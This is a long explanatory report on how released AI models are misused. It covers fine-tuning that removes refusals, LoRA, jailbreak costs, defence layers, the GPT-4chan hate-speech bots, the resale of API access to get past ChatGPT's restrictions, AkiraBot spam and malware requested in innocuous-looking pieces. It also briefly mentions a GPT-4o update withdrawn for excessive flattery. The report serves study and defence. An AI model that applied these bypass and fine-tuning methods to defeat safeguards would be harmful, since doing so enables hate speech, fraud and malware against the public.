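# Harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaking of released AI models: the documented cases

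## How models are released, adapted and protected

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. Once a company or research group has released a model, other people can use it in ways its maker forbids. They may retrain it, word a request so that the model answers when it should refuse, or break into a paying customer's account. Documented cases run from GPT-4chan, a language model that its author fine-tuned on hate speech in 2022, to the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that criminals and spies used to attack other people's networks in 2025. What such people can do depends mostly on where the model runs and which protections a request must get past to produce a result.

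### Open-weight and hosted models

Training a model sets its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some models have a trillion or more. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the image generator Stable Diffusion. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the image generator Midjourney, stays on its provider's servers. Customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model.

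As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most makers of open-weight models release the weights but keep back the training data and code, so the common term "open source" usually overstates how open these models are. A company can run a downloaded model on its own servers and sell access to it, with whatever filters it chooses to add, while others can still run the same weights on their own computers.

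A host keeps a good deal of control over a model after release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. The maker can do none of this for a downloaded copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version because outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

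A middle form between the two kinds of release lets customers retrain a hosted model through the API without holding its weights. The host can also withdraw this option. OpenAI closed its self-serve retraining platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

Open release has large benefits. Researchers can inspect the weights directly, hospitals and law firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model to their language when no company would do it for them. The risk grows with the models' capabilities, which are not far behind those of closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven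 months earlier. Capabilities that companies can guard today by hosting their models are therefore likely to be available in open-weight models within a year.

### Pretraining, safety training and refusals

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which for the largest models contains tens of trillions of word fragments. Image generators learn similarly from captioned pictures. Pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, including any harmful knowledge in the training data.

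Later training uses far less data and shapes how the model behaves. People rate its answers or write example answers for it to imitate. Safety training, which is part of this stage, teaches the model to refuse requests its maker considers harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the usual method as pairing harmful requests with refusals. The model also learns to associate refusal with harmless wording in those requests, so it refuses some innocent requests too.

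Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. This explains much of what goes wrong when someone trains the model again.

### Fine-tuning, and why refusals are fragile

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of fine-tuning an image generator on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Businesses fine-tune language models for legal drafting or medical notes. People can also use the same procedure to add a harmful skill or deliberately undo safety training.

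Fine-tuning can also undo safety training by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful ones did. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found the same pattern after training on school mathematics problems.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, investigated why fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. They started with models that answered almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. An earlier theory was that the damage came from a few unusual training examples that conflict with safety training. To test it, the researchers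 compared the effects of the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three did comparable damage, so unusual examples cannot be the main cause.

The researchers' explanation is that safety training builds a narrow route from the model's internal recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disturbs the end of this route. When they examined the intermediate layers of a fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal was still there, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. By swapping internal states between the original and fine-tuned models, they traced the change from refusal to compliance mainly to the final layer. A small number of safety examples restored refusals, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost the ability to recognize harm. This explanation best fits fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless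 data. Deliberate retraining on harmful material may work differently, and it can add abilities that the model never had.

A developer who tests a model only as released will miss part of the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case testing of open-weight models, including malicious fine-tuning.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and for a large model that takes a great deal of memory and leaves a new file as big as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, avoids both. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a correction to it:

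W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA then has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The number r, the rank, is the count of independent patterns from which the correction can be built, and LoRA keeps it very small. Training begins with B at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. (Most versions also multiply BA by a fixed constant.)

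Take GPT-3, a language model that Hu and colleagues adapted to tasks such as turning plain questions into database queries. One of its matrices has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns:

- Full fine-tuning adjusts 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 numbers.
- LoRA with r = 4 adjusts 12,288 × 4 for B and 4 × 12,288 for A, or 98,304 in all.

That is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues corrected only some of the matrices, so the reduction for the whole model was even larger, with the stored file shrinking from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small file works only with the base model, but one copy of the base model can be used with any number of such files.

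LoRA often performs as well as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that it could do so on small and medium datasets in experiments with Llama and Qwen models. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded what its small matrices could hold, and in some tests also when each training step used a large batch of examples. It also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, the part of the model that relates the words of a text to one another. LoRA is meant to make customisation cheap, and people who misuse models benefit from this equally. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that traces child sexual abuse imagery online, notes that LoRA files are easy to share, work offline and are very hard to remove once people have downloaded them.

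### Jailbreaks, stolen accounts and missing safeguards

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters were meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks disguise a request, and others divide it into parts that look harmless. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the user has to repeat it in each new conversation. If the model is hosted, the provider can study the attempt and train the model to resist it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model that has lost its refusals this way will answer a plainly worded harmful request from anyone who later uses that copy.

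Models vary widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute reported that every leading model its testers had tried could be jailbroken, but that the effort needed for some had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four hosted models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no general-purpose jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. It puts the cost for the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 each. These estimates cover only the attacks one team tried,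 and a better attack can quickly lower them.

Account theft is a failure of account security rather than of the model's safeguards. A customer's software identifies itself to a hosted service with an API key, a secret code that the provider also uses for billing. A thief who obtains the key gets the model with its refusals and filters intact, though the thief can then jailbreak it. The provider bills the victim for the thief's use and may cut off the victim's access.

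If a service offers a function without a safeguard against a harmful use, an ordinary request is enough to misuse it. Users may have obtained sexualised pictures of real people from Grok's image editing in this way. Sellers can also make it unclear which method was used. WormGPT was marketed to criminals as a chatbot free of restrictions, but the product name alone does not show whether it used a retrained model or a jailbroken one.

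### The layers of defence

No single safeguard is reliable, so makers and governments stack several. The table follows them from the training data outwards to the courts.

| Layer | How it works | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The maker removes dangerous material before pretraining | Survives, though further training can supply what was missing |
| Refusals | Safety training teaches the model to decline | Survive until someone fine-tunes them away |
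| Classifiers | Separate models check requests or outputs and block harmful ones | Lost if the user leaves them out |
| Account checks | The provider verifies who its customers are | Lost |
| Monitoring | The provider searches use for signs of abuse | Lost |
| Bans | The provider closes abusive accounts | Lost |
| Takedowns | A model-sharing site deletes a model or an altered version | Stop new downloads from that site; existing copies remain |
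| Licence terms | The maker forbids certain uses by contract | Still bind, if the maker can find the user |
| Criminal law | The state punishes the use or the tool | Still applies, if police can find the offender |

Filtering training data is the most durable technical protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which it resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, it works when developers remove a whole field of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It does little against general tendencies like toxic language, which a model can pick up from a few examples. Nobody yet knows whether it can separate attack from defence in computer security, where both draw on the same knowledge.

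Hosted services rely heavily on classifiers for protection. Anthropic runs them on its servers, where they can stop an answer midway, and Google lets business customers adjust filters for four categories of harm, as *Beyond Training* (2026) reports. Because filters that check only text can miss indirect wording, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's account of its methods, recommends combining them with monitors that track the model's internal computation. Publishing such filters with open weights helps honest developers, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

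How well account checks work depends on who does them. *Beyond Training* lists cases in which the provider leaves identity or age checks to the business that builds on its model. Monitoring can miss a task that a user splits across several conversations, and a ban does not stop a user from opening another account.

Takedowns deter casual users most, because determined users can look for a copy of the deleted model stored or posted elsewhere. Sites also enforce their rules unevenly. Hawkins and colleagues found many model variants made to imitate real people on sites whose terms prohibited such variants.

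In principle, criminal law has the widest reach because it applies to people wherever the model runs, but it has gaps. British law already bans AI CSAM (child sexual abuse material made wholly or partly with generative AI) however it was produced. When the Internet Watch Foundation reviewed the law in March 2026, Parliament was still considering a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a model designed to generate AI CSAM. No US federal statute then explicitly covered such models, although prosecutors could charge people who produced the images.

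### Four questions for every case

Cases that differ as much as a hate-speech chatbot and a network intrusion need common questions if a reader is to compare them.

**How was the misuse discovered?** The host of a model has records of what its customers did, and several companies publish threat reports describing misuse they detected on their own or others' systems. Nobody has such records for a model on a private computer, and its user can also strip the hidden marks that identify AI-made content, so researchers, hotlines, police and victims have to discover the misuse. The public record is therefore bound to contain more detail about hosted models, and much of that detail comes from companies describing their own products. A lack of reports about an open-weight model is weak evidence that nobody misuses it.

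The resources needed for an attack may be measured in money, hours of work or skill, and should be kept separate from the victims' losses. Prices from laboratory tests are only a guide to what offenders pay. The time needed also depends on the subject. In Davies's account, testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content.

A safeguard can be bypassed, removed or missing from the start. It may also work too late, as when a provider bans an account after the damage is done. Each case needs a different remedy, since better refusals, for example, would not prevent the theft of an API key.

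A harmful answer in a test shows what a model can do, but not whether anyone has been harmed. A download count shows interest in a file, but not how many images people made with it or whom they hurt. Identified victims, lost money, systems broken into and convictions are firmer evidence of harm. Even these don't establish uplift, which is how much more the person could do with the model than with the other means available. A fraudster who would have sent the same messages without AI has done real harm, but the model may have added little to it.

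## GPT-4chan: a language model fine-tuned on hate speech

GPT-4chan is a language model that imitates the users of /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are routine. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made it by fine-tuning an open-weight model. His bots used it to write more than 30,000 posts on /pol/. On June 3, 2022, he published a video about the bots and released the model for anyone to download.

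### The model and the bots

GPT-4chan's base model and training data were both free. The base model was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-J is also the reported base of WormGPT, a chatbot that appeared on criminal forums a year later. The training data came from an archive of /pol/ that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had published in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* to help researchers study the board. The archive contains 134.5 million posts in more than 3.3 million threads from June 2016 to November 2019, most of which 4chan no longer keeps.

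Fine-tuning on the archive gave GPT-J the board's vocabulary and tone. According to The Next Web, Kilcher also built the structure of the threads into the system, so the bots could reply to what other people had just written. The work took about three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov, then a PhD student at Stanford, in his account of the affair in The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI. Kilcher first planned to write a paper on whether the bots could pass for people, but he dropped the plan.

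Accounts of the bots' activity differ slightly. *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (Vice, 2022) reports that nine bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours. Kilcher put this at more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day, which is plausible, since /pol/ received around 150,000 posts a day. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) counts ten bots and 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) attributes the gap between the two periods to Kilcher adjusting the bots after users spotted them.

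### How users noticed the bots

Users of the board noticed the bots on their own, mainly because the bots posted so much. Kilcher had made his traffic appear to come from the Seychelles, and people saw that someone from this small country was posting all over the board. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022) recounts that they named the poster "seychelles anon". Some started threads to work out who it was, and suspected a government agent or a whole team. Others suggested a bot, but were told that a bot would not answer like that.

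Empty posts convinced users that a bot was posting. People on /pol/ often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not add a picture. According to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, many users took about two days to realise that something was wrong, and many noticed only one of the bots. Users kept accusing one another of being bots for days after Kilcher switched his off.

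Users spotted the bots by the volume of their posts, the posts' apparent origin and a software fault, rather than by their opinions or prose. A bot that posted as often as an ordinary person would have been much harder to find. Even after spotting the bots, users knew only that they had been arguing with a machine. The rest is known because Kilcher described it in his video and kept logs of the bots' conversations, which he offered to researchers.

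### Hugging Face's response

Kilcher put the model on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open-weight models, where visitors could download it or try it in their browser. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that the site had no content policy for such a case and no moderation department comparable to those of social networks. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, drew attention to the model on Twitter the day it was released.

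Hugging Face at first decided to keep hosting the model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the decision in *Decision to Post*, a thread that KCramer started on the model's page. Delangue called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought that researchers could learn from the model, partly because large language models already train on some text of this kind. The company required the video and the model's documentation to warn clearly about the model's faults, and it required the removal of the browser demonstration. One commenter replied that the demonstration was the smaller danger, since anyone with the weights could generate posts automatically and in far greater numbers, as Kilcher had just done.

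On June 7 the company rushed out a "gating" feature, which limits who can download a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan. It soon blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several of them had posted copies elsewhere. In *GPT-4chan*, the model card he published as ykilcher, Kilcher denies any connection with the copies. (A model card documents a model's purpose and limits.) One person who wanted the model for research complained that it would no longer load, and another user told them where to find a copy.

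Delaying the release might have achieved more. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face beforehand, when gating was not ready, and Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait. A first version of gating was ready only four days after the release. Kurenkov adds that Kilcher could have managed without it by asking researchers to email him for the model, as he did for the logs.

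### A model with no refusals to defeat

EleutherAI had pretrained GPT-J but given it essentially no safety training, so the model would continue hateful text as readily as any other text. Creating GPT-4chan therefore didn't require a jailbreak or training to remove refusals. Fine-tuning made hateful text the model's usual output.

Kilcher would have faced more obstacles with a hosted model. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont who had worked with OpenAI's GPT-3, told Vice that GPT-3's guardrails ruled out a bot like this. On Twitter she argued that Kilcher chose GPT-J because OpenAI would have banned him for trying to build the bot with its model. Whatever his reasons, no provider could stop him because GPT-J's weights were openly available.

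4chan, where Kilcher posted, tries to block posts made through services that hide a user's location, but he got around those controls. By his own account, the board did block him at some point, but his bots had time to write thousands of posts. The model broke none of Hugging Face's rules when he uploaded it there. His model card "strongly recommended" against using the model in the real world without strict limits, but following that advice was voluntary.

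A university would also have required an ethics board to approve an experiment on people who had not agreed to it. Vee points out that Kilcher was working outside any institution, so no such review applied. Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling".

### Did 4chan make the model more truthful?

In the video, Kilcher claimed that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" produced a more truthful model. The claim, which attracted wide interest, was based on TruthfulQA, a test on which GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3.

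*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they believe a common myth. It is meant to test whether models have picked up the same myths from human writing. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless description of a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The largest models generally did worst, because they were better at imitating what people write.

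The comparison that Kilcher stressed used the multiple-choice form of the test, in which the model writes nothing. For each question, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of several listed answers, only one of which is true, and marks the question correct if the true answer has the highest probability. GPT-4chan scored 0.225. Random guessing would be expected to score 0.226, a difference of less than one question out of 817.

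GPT-J and GPT-3 scored even further below chance, because they had learned the myths well enough to pick them over the true answers. Kurenkov thinks that fine-tuning on a narrower set of text most likely made GPT-4chan forget some of the myths and answer more randomly, which raises a score that starts below chance. By this reasoning, fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised its score even more. Whatever the cause, GPT-4chan did no better than guessing, so its score is not evidence that it can tell truth from falsehood.

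GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers, but that result is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both pass. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. Kurenkov suggests that GPT-4chan may have gained points for irrelevant replies. The automatic judge may also have scored answers in the style of /pol/ incorrectly, because it was a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned on their own reference answers and on the output of more ordinary models.

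Kilcher later said the result had exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks, which Vee accepts as a real contribution. Kurenkov objects that Kilcher had presented the score as a fact about the model, though Mellor reports that Kilcher did admit the test's shortcomings. The model card warns against treating the output as truthful, but then reports that GPT-4chan "significantly" outperforms competing models on truthfulness.

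*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* has since replaced the test's long list of answers with a choice between two, because newer models might spot the odd one out without knowing which answer was true. It also stresses that the test covers only a narrow part of truthfulness. The most capable models now tend to score highest on the test, so a model can no longer look good merely by guessing.

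### The dispute over harm

Critics called the project harmful. In KCramer's thread, Kilcher challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm from the model's availability that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words could not have caused. He argued that people on /pol/ expect both bots and foul language, and that his bots were mild by the board's standards. He had limited how long they ran and had not released their code, which he considered the hard part of the engineering. He also said the model was difficult to aim at a particular target.

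Oakden-Rayner objected that Kilcher had exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to tens of thousands of hateful messages without their knowledge, on a site with a known risk of radicalisation. She wrote that no ethics board would have allowed it. She did not object to training a model on 4chan and studying it, but she wanted access to the model restricted, and pointed to medical research, where people who want sensitive data must register, describe their project and sign an agreement.

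On June 21 Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By July 5 it had 360 signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio as well as Papasavva and Zannettou, whose archive Kilcher had used. The signatories accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but saw none for posting 30,000 messages in the style of /pol/ without saying that a bot had written them. Their main objection was therefore to the bots. Vee also regards the release of the model as a breach of research ethics.

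In response to Kilcher's comparison with other models, Kurenkov granted that GPT-J could produce hate speech but pointed out that GPT-4chan did so by default. Kilcher had also outlined how he made the model and linked to code for running it on a server, which would have left much less work for someone who could program but had never trained a model. Kilcher conceded that more information always has some effect, but doubted that the effect mattered in this case. He said that most websites require a login, and that having the model would not get a bot past it.

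Their disagreement is about how much uplift the model provided, which depends on the user's skills. The finished model saved real work for a programmer with no experience of AI, but anyone able to fine-tune GPT-J could already get the same archive for free, as Kurenkov acknowledges. His claim that the 1,400 downloads were clearly not by academics is less convincing, because a download count does not show who downloaded the model.

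Kilcher's demand for a documented harm was also premature, because he made it within days of the release, when later misuse could hardly have come to light. Kurenkov compared it to publishing a malware toolkit and declaring it safe because nobody had yet reported an attack. More than four years later, there is still little to report. In November 2026, the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, listed two news articles, both from 2022, and no later use of the model (*Incident 259*). Later use could still have gone unrecorded, since hateful posts aren't labeled with the model that generated them.

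The most clearly documented harm to a particular person was the transphobic and other hateful messages that people, not the bots, sent Oakden-Rayner for criticising Kilcher. Kilcher condemned the messages. Nobody has measured how the bots' posts affected readers, but Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought that they had reinforced the board's views and might have pushed someone over the edge.

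Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all. He thought he could have spent the time on something equally influential and better for the community.

### Later research with 4chan data

The model card proposes one constructive use, detecting toxic text. A researcher would compare how probable a sentence is under GPT-4chan and under GPT-J. If fine-tuning on /pol/ has made the sentence much more probable, the sentence is likely to be toxic. Kilcher reported promising first results. Kurenkov agreed that the model could help such research, but noted that four earlier projects had trained models to generate hate speech for similar purposes without releasing them.

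More recent studies have used 4chan data to make models less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about a billion parameters from scratch on clean web text, adding different amounts of the archive that Kilcher had used. They then applied "steering", which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while it generates text. They reasoned that a model trained on more toxic text forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, so steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

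| Pretraining data | Toxicity score with no steering | With weak steering | With strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| Clean text plus 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from one of the researchers' two tests. Training on 4chan data made the models more toxic before correction but easier to correct, so the benefit depends on someone applying the correction. A mix with 10% 4chan data worked best. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

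*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a language model rewrites posts from /pol/ to remove the abuse and keep the facts. A small Google model fine-tuned on the cleaned posts did better than the original model on a quiz about those facts. It also sounded more like a person, and a larger model asked to identify machine-written replies missed 31% of its replies, compared with about 4% of the original's. The cleaned posts evidently keep some of the human manner that had helped Kilcher's bots pass as people on the board.

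## ChatGPT and its API used to write malware and spam

OpenAI's ChatGPT is a hosted model, unlike GPT-4chan. Within a month of its release at the end of November 2022, members of hacking forums were showing one another what they had made with it.

### The first malware, December 2022

The security company Check Point searched several large hacking forums for criminal uses of ChatGPT. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI*, published on January 6, 2023, describes three cases.

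On December 29 a forum member started a thread about using ChatGPT for malware. He had been trying to recreate malicious programs from descriptions in published research, and he posted one that searches a computer for 12 common types of file, such as PDFs and Office documents, and sends copies to a server. Check Point examined the code and confirmed that it did this, but noted that the files were sent unencrypted, so others could intercept them. The member had shared hacking tools before, and Check Point thought he wanted to teach less skilled criminals.

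Eight days earlier, a member called USDoD had posted what he said was the first script he had ever written, a mix of functions for signing, encrypting and decrypting files. Another member thought the code looked like OpenAI's, and USDoD confirmed that OpenAI's tool had helped him. If its errors were fixed, the script could have been turned into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. USDoD was not a programmer, but he was well known on the forums for selling stolen databases and access to companies' networks. The third case was a thread about building an online market for illegal goods, with sample code that looked up cryptocurrency prices.

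Check Point called the tools "pretty basic" and thought it too early to say whether criminals would adopt ChatGPT. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and thought it mattered because it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities. USDoD's script supports this, though the only evidence that he was a beginner is his own claim. Check Point identified no victims of any of the three programs. Much of the code also had lawful uses, such as copying and compressing files for backups.

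### Access for sale at $5.50 per 100 queries

A month later, Check Point's *Cybercriminals Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions to Generate Malicious Content* (2023) reported that criminals were selling a way around ChatGPT's restrictions. According to the report, ChatGPT refused to write malware or a phishing email in a bank's name (phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or money), but OpenAI's API had "very few if any anti-abuse measures in place". One forum member advertised a bot on the messaging app Telegram that passed customers' requests to the API. The first 20 queries were free, and every further 100 cost $5.50. Another member posted a basic script that queried the API directly.

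Rappler's *Cybercriminals bypass OpenAI ChatGPT restrictions*, citing Ars Technica, identifies the model behind the bot as text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Customers did not need a jailbreak, because OpenAI had put its restrictions in ChatGPT's interface and the bot used the API, which bypassed them. The seller charged five and a half cents a query, mostly for convenience, since anyone with an API account could have done the same. Check Point showed that the bot would write a phishing email and malicious code, but gave no figures for its sales. Later that year, other sellers began marketing chatbots as unrestricted, starting with WormGPT.

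These findings are out of date. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company's models consistently refused openly malicious requests. Models have also become much better at programming, so Check Point's low opinion of the code applies only to the models of that winter.

### AkiraBot

AkiraBot is a program that posts advertisements in the contact forms and customer-service chats of small businesses' websites. *AkiraBot*, published by the security company SentinelOne in April 2025, traces the program's files back to September 2024. The messages offered to improve a business's position in search results. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* reports that the service cost about $30 a month and calls it a scam.

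AkiraBot copied text from each target's website and sent it to gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, along with an outline of a sales message. The model added a short description of the business, so the sender seemed to have looked at the site. The messages differed from one another and the bot kept changing the web address it advertised, which made them harder for a filter to recognise than ordinary spam that repeats the same text. The operator had put much more work into delivery than into the text. The bot imitated a human visitor's browser, used outside services to solve the puzzles that websites set to keep bots out, and hid where its traffic came from.

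SentinelOne counted the targets from the bot's own logs, which listed more than 420,000 different websites. The logs from January 2025 recorded more than 80,000 websites that the bot had successfully spammed and about 11,000 where it had failed, a success rate of about seven in eight. The 420,000 figure comes from a different set of logs, so dividing 80,000 by it does not give the bot's success rate, and the total number of websites spammed may be well above 80,000. Success means only that a website accepted the message, and nobody has established how many owners read it or paid.

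Generating one message for each of the 420,000 websites would have cost about $100 in total, assuming 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per request and 150 per answer. OpenAI's list price for gpt-4o-mini was 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens.

SentinelOne linked the bot's many versions through credentials left in their code. Every version contained one of two OpenAI API keys, and all used the same login for the service that disguised their traffic. This suggested a single actor, whom SentinelOne did not identify. After SentinelOne shared its research, OpenAI replied that it had disabled "the API key involved" and would disable any related assets it found. By then, the bot had been active for about seven months, and OpenAI did not say it had noticed the bot earlier.

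### Requests that look harmless

A model can recognise and refuse a request for a program that steals passwords, but refusing to write a friendly message to a flower shop would make it useless to honest marketing firms, which make such requests all the time. AkiraBot did harm by sending messages like this to a huge number of people who had not asked for them. OpenAI could see the volume of requests and their repeated outline, but not where the messages went. A website's owner saw one message and had no way of knowing about the rest. SentinelOne could see the whole operation because it had both the program and its logs.

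Malware can be hard to recognise when its developer asks for it in pieces. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking developer whose direct requests its models had refused. The developer then asked for separate components, none harmful by itself, and probably assembled them elsewhere into tools for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request alone. This developer used a few accounts to work on the same code across several conversations, which suggested a continuing project.

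Scam messages can also be hard to recognize individually. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes accounts, probably in Cambodia, that wrote short recruitment messages offering high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. A single message could pass for a careless job advertisement, but the accounts were producing them in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Similarly, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign whose operators asked for code to log in to several social networks automatically, which an ordinary marketing agency might also want.

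### How much spam AI writes

The best measurement of AI-written spam comes from Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025). In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, they studied unwanted and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

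The researchers had no labels showing whether a person or an AI had written each spam email. To measure each detector's false-positive rate, they assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release and calculated the share that the detector flagged as AI-written. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves. All three detectors flagged a steadily rising share of spam as AI-written after ChatGPT's release, and the published estimates come from the most precise of them.

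A little algebra shows how a detector's errors affect such an estimate. Suppose that a detector flags a share f of all emails. It catches a share t of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share p of the human ones. If s is the true share of AI-written emails, then

f = ts + p(1 − s), and so s = (f − p) / (t − p).

In a hypothetical case where a detector flags 42% of all emails, catches 82% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the human-written ones, the true AI-written share is 50%. The flagged share is too low because the detector misses more AI-written emails than it wrongly flags human-written ones. A detector with very few false positives can therefore support a claim that "at least" a certain share of emails is AI-written.

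The false-positive rate is the most doubtful part of the estimate. The researchers measured it on emails from 2022, and it may have risen since then if people have begun to write more like chatbots or correct their English with other software. In that case, the estimate would be too high. Emails that a person drafted and a model polished are also hard to classify.

The sample also leaves out any AI-written emails good enough to escape Barracuda's filters, and most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The study therefore doesn't support Wang's (2025) broader claim that models now write over half of all spam, made in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, an article from the university where several of the researchers work. A 51% share also doesn't show that there is more spam than before, or that more people fall for it.

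Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that AI-written spam was more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than other spam, but put no more pressure on the reader to act quickly. Some of the AI-written emails were rewordings of the same message, apparently to test which version would get past filters and attract more clicks. Barracuda concluded that attackers mainly used AI to refine their wording, not to change their tactics.

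Tailoring a message to its reader seems to help more than polishing it. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a model wrote phishing emails using personal information found by an automated web search. People clicked on these almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. AkiraBot also tailored its messages, but to businesses rather than individuals.

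### What OpenAI detects and bans

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. When it presented the October report, OpenAI said that people who misuse its models generally "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

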